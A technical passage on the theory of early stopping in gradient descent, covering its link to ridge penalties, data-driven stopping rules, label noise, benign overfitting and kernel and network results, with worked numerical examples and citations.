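The logistic loss has no such formulas, but the comparison inequality used to count the steps to separation contains the penalty. Its right-hand side, L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt), is the penalised loss of u at strength 1/(ηt). This is why the earlier bounds on the penalty strength and the number of steps agree. In the running example, a penalty strength of up to 0.00014 on the summed loss, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the averaged loss, guarantees separation. At η = 1, the loss bound first guarantees separation at 7.1 million steps, which is the reciprocal of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

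Wu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on early stopping, used the inequality to compare the solutions themselves. Let u be the minimiser of the penalised loss at ρ = 1/(ηt). Inserting it into the inequality and rearranging gives

½‖wₜ − u‖² − ½‖u‖² ≤ ηt(L(u) − L(wₜ)).

Because L is convex, L(u) − L(wₜ) is at most ⟨∇L(u), u − wₜ⟩. At the minimiser the gradient of the loss balances the penalty, so ∇L(u) = −u/(ηt), and the right-hand side is at most −⟨u, u − wₜ⟩. Expanding the squares then leaves

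‖wₜ − u‖² ≤ ½‖wₜ‖².

The penalised solution u therefore lies in a ball around wₜ whose radius is 0.707 times the length of wₜ. The angle between u and wₜ is at most 45 degrees, and the length of wₜ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the length of u. This holds at every step for any convex, smooth loss, at the learning rates that the comparison inequality allows.

Lengths that differ by a factor of up to 3.4 match only loosely, and a 45-degree difference in direction can be the difference between a good classifier and a poor one. The data set with one awkward example shows a more typical difference. Gradient descent at η = 1 separates it after about 220,000 steps, with weights of about (7.6, 37.5). The penalised solution at ρ = 1/220,000 is about (7.2, 31.1), 17% shorter and 1.6 degrees away. The penalised solution still misclassifies the awkward example, with an output of −0.9, and separates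 the data only once ρ falls to about 1/375,000.

Gradient descent is ahead because it adds up old gradients. Starting from zero, wₜ equals ηt times the average negative gradient over the steps so far, while u equals ηt times the negative gradient at u itself. The awkward example's gradient was largest early in training, when its output was −6.6. Those early gradients still count towards wₜ, but the example contributes to u only through its smaller gradient at u.

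*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to mirror descent. The matching penalty is then a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance that depends on the version of mirror descent.

### Whether the two paths meet

On separable data, the penalised solution has the same limiting direction as gradient descent. As ρ shrinks, the penalised solution grows without bound and its direction approaches that of w*, so the angle between the two solutions tends to zero. The distance between them may not tend to zero, because two long vectors can be nearly parallel and still far apart.

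The max-margin direction is a weighted sum of support vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that the distance tends to zero if the support vectors with positive coefficients in that sum span the same space as all the examples. This holds, for instance, when every example has a positive coefficient, which is common in high dimensions. The parts of wₜ and u perpendicular to w* then converge to the same finite vector, so only the components along w* can differ.

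For gradient descent and the penalised solution to have the same component a along w*, the penalty ρ must be roughly 1/(ηt ln t) rather than 1/(ηt). Late in training, exp(γa) is proportional to ηt for gradient descent, whereas for the penalised solution at ρ = 1/(ηt), γa·exp(γa) is proportional to ηt with the same constant. The penalised solution's component is therefore smaller by about ln(γa)/γ, which grows slowly without limit.

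When the condition fails, there may be no choice of penalty that keeps the two paths close. The counterexample of Wu and colleagues has two positive examples, at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), with γ₂ smaller than γ. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and both examples have margin γ. But the first example alone determines that direction, so the second has a coefficient of zero, and the examples with positive coefficients span only a line. The second example still keeps increasing the second coordinate of the weights, which grows without bound, though much more slowly than the first coordinate. As before, gradient descent accumulates past gradients and the penalised solution does not. If the penalty is chosen to make the first coordinates equal, the second coordinates drift apart. However the penalty is matched to the stopping time, the distance between the paths grows at least like ln ln‖wₜ‖.

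This divergence is very slow. With γ = 0.5, the length of wₜ after 10¹² steps is only about 50, and ln ln 50 is about 1.4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distance always tends to either zero or infinity, depending on the geometry of the data.

### Choosing the stopping time from data

A stopping time, like a penalty strength, has to be chosen. The most common method is to hold out part of the data, train on the rest and stop when the error on the held-out part starts to rise. This requires no knowledge of the noise or the true function, but it leaves fewer examples for training. For classification, one also has to choose between monitoring the loss and the classification error, since the validation loss can rise while the validation error is still falling, as it did in the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues.

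Leave-one-out cross-validation uses all the data by training once without each example and testing on the example left out. Done naively, this takes 1,000 runs in the running example. Generalised cross-validation avoids the extra runs by correcting the training error for the effective number of parameters. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that, for high-dimensional least squares, generalised cross-validation does not converge to the true prediction error of early-stopped gradient descent, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation converges to it uniformly over the whole run.

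Other rules use a formula. The one by Raskutti and colleagues, for the squared loss, balances two errors. The first is the signal not yet fitted, which they bound by a constant over ηt. The second is the noise already fitted, which is about σ²/n for each fitted pattern, where σ measures the noise in the labels. Let d be the number of patterns fitted so far, counting a pattern with eigenvalue λ as ηtλ/n until that reaches 1. Rearranged, their rule is to stop just before

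ηt · d > n/(4e²σ²).

Suppose the kernel matrix of 1,000 inputs has eigenvalues 600/i² (600, 150, 67 and so on). At η = 1 the rule stops after 20 steps if σ = 0.5 and after 51 if σ = 0.25, so misjudging the noise level by a factor of two changes the stopping time by a factor of about 2.5. The rule also assumes that the true function lies in the kernel's function space and has length at most one there, which is hard to check.

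Classification with labels of ±1 and the squared loss removes one of these unknowns. The noise is the difference between a label and its expected value. It always lies in an interval of length 2, so σ = 1 is valid for any distribution. The resulting rule is cautious, and in the example it stops after 8 steps even if the labels are almost free of noise.

Raskutti and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two others in simulations of 10 to 300 examples, with σ estimated from the data. One held out half of the examples, and the other used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds a correction based on σ to the training error. Their rule had the lowest error with more than about 50 examples. They caution that the other two may do better when the true function does not match the kernel. They also proved that choosing a ridge penalty by almost the same formula, with 1/ρ in place of ηt,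 gives the same type of error bound.

The minimum discrepancy principle is simpler. It stops training when the average squared residual has fallen to the noise variance, since any further decrease must come from fitting noise. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) develops a rule of this kind, which needs no eigenvalues but still depends on σ.

The rule of Yao and colleagues doesn't require σ or the eigenvalues. For a constant learning rate, it stops after n^(1/(2r+2)) steps, rounded up, where r describes how strongly the true function concentrates on the leading patterns. For 1,000 examples, this means 10 steps if r = 0.5 and 4 if r = 2. But r is a property of the unknown function, so the rule gives the rate at which the stopping time should grow with n, not the stopping time itself. The rule also applies to classification, with the sign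 of the fitted output as the predicted class.

In *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) compute a stopping time before training. They start from an upper bound on the expected error, which is the average absolute residual plus 2C‖w‖/√n, where C bounds the length of the inputs. The second term is an explicit penalty on the length of the weights. With 1,000 inputs of length one, each unit of weight length adds 0.063 to the bound. Gradient flow lowers the first term and raises the second. Both terms can be computed from the eigenvalues and the labels, so a numerical solver can estimate when their sum stops falling.

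This method needs neither the noise level nor any assumption about the distribution of the data. It covers linear models trained on the squared loss, and for networks it applies only to a linear model on top of fixed features, as in Hoang and colleagues' example with handwritten digits. They also say that it suits models with no more parameters than examples. With more parameters, the error can fall again later in training, so stopping at the first minimum may be a mistake.

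### Stopping rules for overparameterised classification

For the logistic loss on overparameterised data, the stopping rules with the strongest guarantees all depend on the true distribution. The oracle rule of Wu and colleagues stops training when the training loss falls to that of the true weight vector, which is the minimum discrepancy principle applied to the logistic loss. If that vector must be truncated because its norm is very large or infinite, the best truncation point also depends on the covariance of the inputs.

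*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) uses the length of the weights to decide when to stop training. The data form two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ with a common covariance matrix Σ, and a fixed fraction of the labels is flipped. The best classifier is w° = Σ⁻¹μ, and training stops at the first step where ‖wₜ‖ ≥ 4‖w°‖.

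The factor 4 follows from the comparison inequality. The weights with the lowest expected logistic loss, v, point in the same direction as w° and are at most twice as long. At the stopping time, wₜ is therefore at least twice as long as v, so its distance from v is at least ‖v‖. The inequality then implies that the training loss of wₜ is no higher than that of v. Since a single step adds at most 1 to the length in the paper's setting, wₜ is also shorter than 4‖w°‖ + 1.

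The rule does not use the fraction of flipped labels, but it does need ‖w°‖, which depends on the inverse of Σ. With more input dimensions than examples, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so a practitioner cannot substitute it for Σ. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) addresses the practical side of this problem, but using a held-out set is still the only one of these methods that applies to any loss and any model.

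## When to stop before the data are separated

Tuning a stopping time is only worthwhile if training until the data are separated can make predictions worse. This depends mainly on the labels. If the inputs determine the labels, longer training barely increases test error. If the labels are partly random, the effect of longer training depends on how the inputs are distributed.

### Labels without noise

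Suppose one linear rule classifies every input that can occur with a margin of at least γ, and all inputs have length at most one. Every training set is then separable. Shamir proved that the test error after T steps on n examples is at most of order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

for every T, ignoring logarithms. The simplest version of the proof covers gradient flow on the exponential loss, and nearly the same argument covers gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

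The proof shows that most training examples reach a good margin long before all of them do. When the average training loss is ε, the weights have length at most 2 ln(1/ε)/γ. At most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss above ε/p, so all the others have label times output of at least ln(p/ε). Dividing by the length of the weights gives these examples a margin of at least

(γ/2) · (1 − ln(1/p)/ln(1/ε)).

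With γ = 0.1 and a training time of a million, ε is at most 0.0001, so at least 99% of the examples have a margin of 0.025 or more. Standard generalisation bounds require a good margin on only most of the examples, and add the fraction without one to the bound on the error.

In the running example, both terms of the bound equal 0.1 at T = 1,000, and the guarantee stops improving there. Separating the same data can take up to 2.9 million steps, about 3,000 times as many. The extra steps do no harm, but they correct only a few training examples, which represent a small part of the distribution.

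### Stability and the tail of the loss

Shamir's bound is on the test error, which counts mistakes. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, proved a bound of the same form for the test loss. They proved it by measuring how much the trained weights depend on any single example.

Compare a run on all n examples with a run in which example i contributes no loss. When the loss is convex and the learning rate small enough, a gradient step never pushes two weight vectors further apart. The two runs can therefore separate only through the gradient of example i itself, which for the logistic loss is at most its loss times η/n. Averaged over i, the distance between the runs after T steps is at most η/n times the sum of the training losses along the way. This sum grows only like ln²T/γ², and the expected test loss is therefore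 at most of order

ln²T/(γ²T) + ln²T/(γ²n).

A lower training loss tightens the bound on the gap between test and training loss, so there is no trade-off between fitting and generalising here. Despite the good rate, the bound can be too large to be useful. For 1,000 examples with margin 0.1, its second term is 4.8 at T = 1,000. With a million examples and a million steps, that term is about 0.02, before constants.

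The result depends on how fast the loss decays for well-classified examples. If the loss falls like 1/zᵅ instead of exponentially, the weights must grow much longer to reach a given loss, and the bound becomes

(1/γ)^(2α/(2+α)) · (T^(−α/(2+α)) + T^(2/(2+α))/n).

The bound's second term grows like a power of T, so the bound is lowest when T is of order n. The direction that gradient descent approaches is also worse for such losses. Its margin can be as small as order n^(−1/(α+1)), even when a much larger margin is possible. The table compares the two guarantees on test error for a million examples, leaving out constants and γ.

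| Tail exponent α | Stopped at T of order n | Trained to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |

Schliserman and Koren conclude that early stopping can strictly improve test performance with these losses, even without label noise. They base this on comparing two upper bounds, though, and a small margin allows a high test error but doesn't guarantee one. Tails that decay faster than exponentially don't help either, because they worsen the stability bound. In their analysis, the exponential tail of the logistic loss is a good compromise.

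### Why test loss can rise while test error does not

Schliserman and Koren (2023) proved nearly matching lower bounds in a second paper, *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Over the classes of losses they consider, the worst-case test loss eventually rises to a constant as T grows, even though the distribution is separable. This takes until ln T is about γ√n for an exponential tail, and about γn^1.5 steps for a 1/z tail. With a million examples and γ = 0.1, that is about e¹⁰⁰ steps for the exponential tail and 100 million for the 1/z tail.

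The data set with one awkward example shows how this happens. Suppose the distribution puts probability 0.999 on the point (1, 0) and 0.001 on (−0.98, 0.199), both with positive labels. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing the rare point. In that case, gradient descent trains only on (1, 0), and at η = 1 the first weight grows like ln t while the second stays at zero. The output on the rare point is −0.98 times the first weight, so the loss there also grows like ln t.

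The test loss in this example is lowest, at 0.008, after about 1,000 steps. It rises to 0.0135 after a million steps and 0.027 after 10¹² steps, while the test error stays at 0.1% throughout. Stopping at the lowest test loss would therefore mean stopping at about T = n, but the test error gives no reason to stop at any particular time.

Test error can fall while test loss rises, as happened in the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues. Suppose a classifier gives every test example an output of size 2 and misclassifies 5% of them. Its average logistic loss is 0.227. If more training increases the outputs to size 6 and lowers the error to 4.5%, the loss rises to 0.272, because each misclassified example now has a loss of 6 instead of 2.1.

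*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into a calibration error, which a simple adjustment of the predicted probabilities can remove after training, and a refinement error, which remains. In the example, the best adjustment shrinks the later classifier's outputs to ln(0.955/0.045) = 3.06 and lowers its loss to 0.184. The earlier classifier's loss after its best adjustment is 0.199, so the later one is better despite its higher raw loss. In experiments across several types of model, the two errors reached their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither. The paper proposes refitting the adjustment after each pass through the training data, stopping when the adjusted loss is lowest, and applying the adjustment at the end. This lowered the test loss.

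### Random labels on separable training data

In the next case, no classifier can separate the distribution, but the training set is small enough to be separable. Wu and colleagues model this with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ. Given an input x, the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀw*)), where w* is the true weight vector, not the max-margin direction. If the true output xᵀw* has a standard deviation of 1, even the true vector misclassifies about 32% of new examples. But if Σ has rank at least n, a linear rule separates the n training examples with probability one.

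Their oracle rule stops training once the training loss falls to that of w*, or of a truncated version u that keeps only the most important directions. Until then, the comparison inequality limits the length of the weights to 2‖u‖. For weights of this length, the test and training losses differ by at most order ‖u‖√(tr Σ/n), where tr Σ is the expected squared length of an input. The test loss of the stopped weights is therefore at most slightly above that of u.

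As n grows, u can include more directions, and the excess test loss (the amount above the lowest possible) tends to zero for every problem of this form, even if w* has infinite length, provided the variance of the true output is finite. If w* has finite length, a sharper analysis gives a faster rate. When the eigenvalues of Σ fall like 1/i², the excess is of order n^(−2/3), or 0.01 for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

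A low excess test loss also implies accurate predicted probabilities and a low excess test error. Wu and colleagues define the calibration error as the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities. This error is at most half the excess test loss, and the excess test error is at most twice the square root of the calibration error. An excess test loss of 0.01 limits the calibration error to 0.005 and the excess test error to about 0.14.

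Training to convergence loses the first two of these. The weights grow without bound, so the predicted probability of almost every input tends to 0 or 1, while the true probability lies strictly between them. Wu and colleagues proved that the test loss diverges and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Both would happen even if the weights pointed exactly along w*. For a true output with standard deviation 1, the calibration error would then tend to about 0.12.

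### The error of every interpolating classifier

Diverging loss does not rule out good classification, because the length of the weights has no effect on the predicted class. Wu and colleagues therefore proved a separate lower bound on the test error. It covers every interpolating classifier, including the max-margin one, under these conditions:

- In coordinates where each direction is weighted by its standard deviation, w* has only k nonzero entries, and n is at least of order k ln k.
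- The variance of the true output lies between two positive constants.
- The rank of Σ is of order n ln n.

They state that, in this setting, with high probability every classifier that separates the training data has an excess test error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Such a classifier would need on the order of exp(1/ε²) examples to reach an excess error of ε, whereas early stopping needs a number polynomial in 1/ε.

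The rate 1/√(ln n) is too strong, although the conclusion survives in a weaker form. Take the simplest case, in which the signal uses one direction, and rescale the inputs so that each of the d directions has variance 1. Write a separating weight vector as a part of length a along w* and a perpendicular part of length b. A constant fraction of the training labels contradict w*, and on each of them the perpendicular part has to overturn an output of order a. A random n × d matrix stretches no vector by more than about √n + √d, which gives

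b²/a² ≥ c · n/(√n + √d)²

for some constant c. With d of order n ln n, the angle between the classifier and w* is therefore at least of order 1/√(ln n).

However, a small angle θ adds only about θ² to the test error. The two classifiers disagree on a fraction θ/π of the inputs, and those inputs lie so close to the boundary of w* that their labels are almost random. The excess error forced by the noise is then of order 1/ln n. One interpolating classifier that attains this order is w* plus the shortest perpendicular vector that corrects just the contradicting labels. That vector has a squared length of order n/d. So, ignoring constants, an excess error of ε requires exp(1/ε) examples rather than exp(1/ε²). For ε = 0.05, that would be about 500 million examples.

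The dimension in this comparison grows with n, so the comparison does not describe collecting more data for one fixed problem, where the training set would stop being separable once n was much larger than the dimension. The comparison also requires the eigenvalues of Σ to decay, because the guarantee for early stopping depends on tr Σ and the length of w*. If all of the roughly 6,900 eigenvalues in a problem with 1,000 examples were 1, that guarantee would be useless as well. The lower bound depends on Σ only through its rank, because rescaling the inputs changes neither separability nor test error.

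Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with n = 1,000 examples in d = 2,000 dimensions. The eigenvalues were 1/i², and w* was 1 in the first 100 directions and 0 in the rest, for which the lowest possible test error is about 29%. The excess test loss and error were small at a well-chosen training time and rose as gradient descent approached separation. The dimension is well below n ln n, so the lower-bound theorem doesn't cover this run, and interpolation can evidently do harm even when the theorem's conditions aren't met. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier does worse than their bound implies, with an excess error that never vanishes, especially when the eigenvalues decay fast.

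### Two Gaussian clusters with flipped labels

Buna and colleagues studied a related problem, the two Gaussian clusters with a fixed fraction of flipped labels described in the discussion of stopping rules. They stop training once the norm of the weights is four times that of the best classifier w°. This rule achieves the best possible rates, matching a lower bound that holds for every method of learning from the data, linear or not.

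The rate comes from balancing two errors. Ignoring directions in which the inputs have variance below a threshold h adds an error of order h, and learning each direction above it adds an error of about 1/n. The best h therefore makes the number of eigenvalues above h equal to nh. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1/i² and n = 1,000, ten eigenvalues are at least 0.01, so h = 0.01 and the excess test error is of order 0.01. The rate is n^(−2a/(2a+1)) for eigenvalues i^(−2a), and (ln n)/n for eigenvalues that decay exponentially.

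These rates rely on a tighter conversion from test loss to test error. The usual conversion, which gave the bound of 0.14 above, limits the excess test error to a constant times the square root of the excess test loss. Buna and colleagues proved that, close to the best linear classifier, the excess test error is at most a constant times the excess test loss itself.

They also proved a lower bound for interpolating classifiers, without requiring sparse weights. The bound is of order n/d when d is much larger than n, and of order 1/ln n when d is of order n ln n, which agrees with the corrected rate above. The next table compares the two rates for eigenvalues 1/i², without constants.

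| Examples | Dimension n ln n | Early stopping | Lower bound for interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 13.8 million | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 billion | 0.000001 | 0.05 |

The lower bound holds even when every label is correct, because the clusters overlap, which puts some examples on the wrong side of the best boundary. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of the labels flipped, the excess test error fell and then rose as training approached separation. The measured rates at the oracle stopping time closely followed the predicted ones.

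### Networks stopped early

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved that an early-stopped two-layer ReLU network can learn from noisy labels. Consistent means that the test loss approaches the lowest value that any function can reach as the data grow. The network's predicted probabilities also approach the true ones. The result assumes only that the inputs are bounded, so the probability of each label can depend on the input in any way.

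The proof compares the trained network with an infinitely wide one whose features stay at their initial values. This reference network can approximate any pattern of label probabilities, but a complicated pattern requires weights with a larger norm. For an excess test loss of order ε, gradient descent takes 1/(8ε) steps and needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, times factors for the input dimension and the norm of the reference weights. So few steps are enough because the network's output is multiplied by ε and training uses a learning rate of 4/ε² to compensate.

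The required width is again very large. If the trainer knows how far the weights should move and limits them to that distance, a width of order 1/ε⁸ is enough, or about 100 million neurons for ε = 0.1. Otherwise the width is of order 1/ε^(40/3), or about 20 trillion neurons for the same ε. For data with little noise and a simple rule, the width falls to the order of the eighth power of the reference weights' length, which corresponds to the 1/γ⁸ width for separable data.

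In this setting, training ends even before the kernel description fails. The theorem guarantees a training loss close to that of the reference network, which is well above zero when labels are noisy, so some training examples remain misclassified. A kernel-regime guarantee of zero training error would need many more steps and would not cover noisy test data.

With the squared loss, early stopping can also let a network predict the true labels of mislabelled training examples. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, consider inputs in K tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster share a true label, but an adversary changes some of the training labels, up to a quarter of those in each cluster when there are two classes labelled ±1. After at most order K steps, ignoring factors that measure how distinct the cluster centres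 are, a two-layer network with smooth activations predicts the true label of every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. The required width depends on K and not on n.

The mechanism appears even in a linear model trained on one cluster. Suppose the training set has 100 inputs of length one, each pair has inner product 0.99, and 20 of the positive labels have been flipped to −1. The kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of 99.01, for the pattern in which all outputs are equal, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01. At η = 1, the first step moves every output to about 0.6, the average label, so the model gives all 100 examples their true label. The remaining errors, which come from the label differences within the cluster, take about 6,900 steps to halve. The outputs for the wrongly labelled examples turn negative only after about 4,700 steps, which is when the training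 set becomes separated.

Between step 1 and step 4,700, the model disagrees with 20 training labels but makes no errors against the true labels. Separating the data also takes large weights. Two unit inputs with inner product 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so giving them outputs of 1 and −1 requires a weight vector of length at least 14, compared with about 0.6 for the average. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, for their network to fit a single wrong label, the weights must travel a distance inversely proportional to the distance between the inputs.

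Their experiments showed the same order of events. A network with 4.8 million parameters, trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, predicted the true label for nearly every training example when training stopped early, even when half of the labels had been randomised. After 200 passes over the data, it fitted almost all of the given labels and its test accuracy had dropped. On 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values of the matrix of network gradients were larger than a tenth of the largest, so on real data, too, the network learns a few patterns quickly and many slowly.

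### When fitting the noise is harmless

In the example with one cluster, separating the data does not harm predictions on new inputs. A new member of the cluster, again with inner product 0.99 to all the others, gets an output of 0.6 at step 1 and at every later step. Each training input has a small component in a direction that no other input shares, and the model fits the wrong labels along these directions. A new input has no component in them, so fitting the wrong labels does not change its output.

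Benign overfitting is the general name for this outcome, in which a classifier fits every noisy label and its test error still approaches the best possible. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, determined when it happens for the max-margin classifier on two clusters centred at μ and −μ with flipped labels. If the input dimension d is much larger than n², the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian and its variances are all comparable, overfitting is benign exactly when

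‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4).

In so many dimensions the noise parts of the inputs are almost orthogonal, and unless the clusters are very far apart, the max-margin direction is close to the unweighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. If p is the fraction of flipped labels, the centres contribute (1 − 2p)nμ to this sum, since each flipped label cancels a correct one. The noise contributes a random vector of length about √(nd). On a new input, the centres' contribution produces an output of size (1 − 2p)n‖μ‖², and the noise produces an output of size √(nd). The centres' output dominates when ‖μ‖² is much larger than √(d/n), which gives the threshold.

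With 1,000 examples in 100 million dimensions, the threshold is about 18. At ‖μ‖ = 100 the signal is about 30 times as large as the noise, before applying the factor 1 − 2p. The first step of gradient descent from zero also points along the sum of the yᵢxᵢ. In this regime the weights point in almost the same direction at the beginning and end of training, so the stopping time hardly affects which class a new input gets. It still affects the predicted probabilities, which become overconfident as the weights grow, so the result on diverging test loss applies here too.

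For widely separated clusters, the excess error includes a term of order n/d that does not shrink as ‖μ‖ grows, just as in the lower bound of Buna and colleagues, so the two lines of work are consistent. Fitting the noise adds about 1/ln n to the excess error if d is of order n ln n, and about 1/n if d is of order n².

In low dimension, training examples must share directions. Ji and colleagues proved that on a line, every rule that fits all the noisy labels and keeps the same sign between neighbours with the same label has an excess test error above a positive constant, however many training examples there are. Suppose the true label is always +1 and one label in five is flipped. Two neighbouring training points are both flipped with probability 0.04, and the rule is then wrong everywhere between them, which raises its error there from 0.2 to 0.8. Its excess error is therefore at least 0.04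 × 0.6 = 0.024. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require many more input dimensions than examples, and studies data of fixed dimension instead.

### Noise, kernels and deep networks

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found exactly when early stopping helps for one family of models. They train a fixed-kernel model by gradient flow on the squared loss, with the number of examples n and the input dimension d growing in proportion. A fraction of the labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. If the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, the kernel matrix K behaves like a multiple of XXᵀ/d + bI. The first term lets the model learn the linear rule, and the second lets it fit each example's label separately.

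At convergence, such a kernel fits every label exactly, but on new inputs it makes the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty of strength b. If b is too small, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises, so early stopping is necessary. If b is too large, the test error falls throughout training but stays higher than it would with a better kernel. At the boundary between these cases, the interpolating classifier has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

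Their formulas give the boundary for training that starts from zero. With a fraction q of random labels, let a = (1 − q)√(2/π). The best b is (1 − a²)/a², which is 1.45 for 20% random labels and 5.3 for 50%. A Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖²/(2d)) on inputs of length √d has b = (eᶜ − 1 − c)/c. With 20% random labels, c = 1 gives b = 0.72, which is below 1.45, so training should stop early. The narrower kernel with c = 2 gives b = 2.2, which is above 1.45, so training should run to the end.

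Their experiments suggest that large networks end up near this boundary. They trained on 2,800 images of cats and 2,800 of dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 images of cars labelled cat or dog at random. Test error on new cats and dogs rose for models with fixed features, and for small or shallow networks, once they began to fit the car labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every car label, and it rose very little afterwards. Results were similar when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová randomised the labels of cats and dogs instead, and when they used the cross-entropy loss with data augmentation.

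In the digit experiment of Li and colleagues, by contrast, late training clearly did damage, though that network had only two convolutional layers. The kernel theory shows that interpolation can be optimal under heavy noise, but it does not explain how a deep network would learn features with the right balance. Existing analyses of shallow networks that learn their features under label noise find that early stopping is better.
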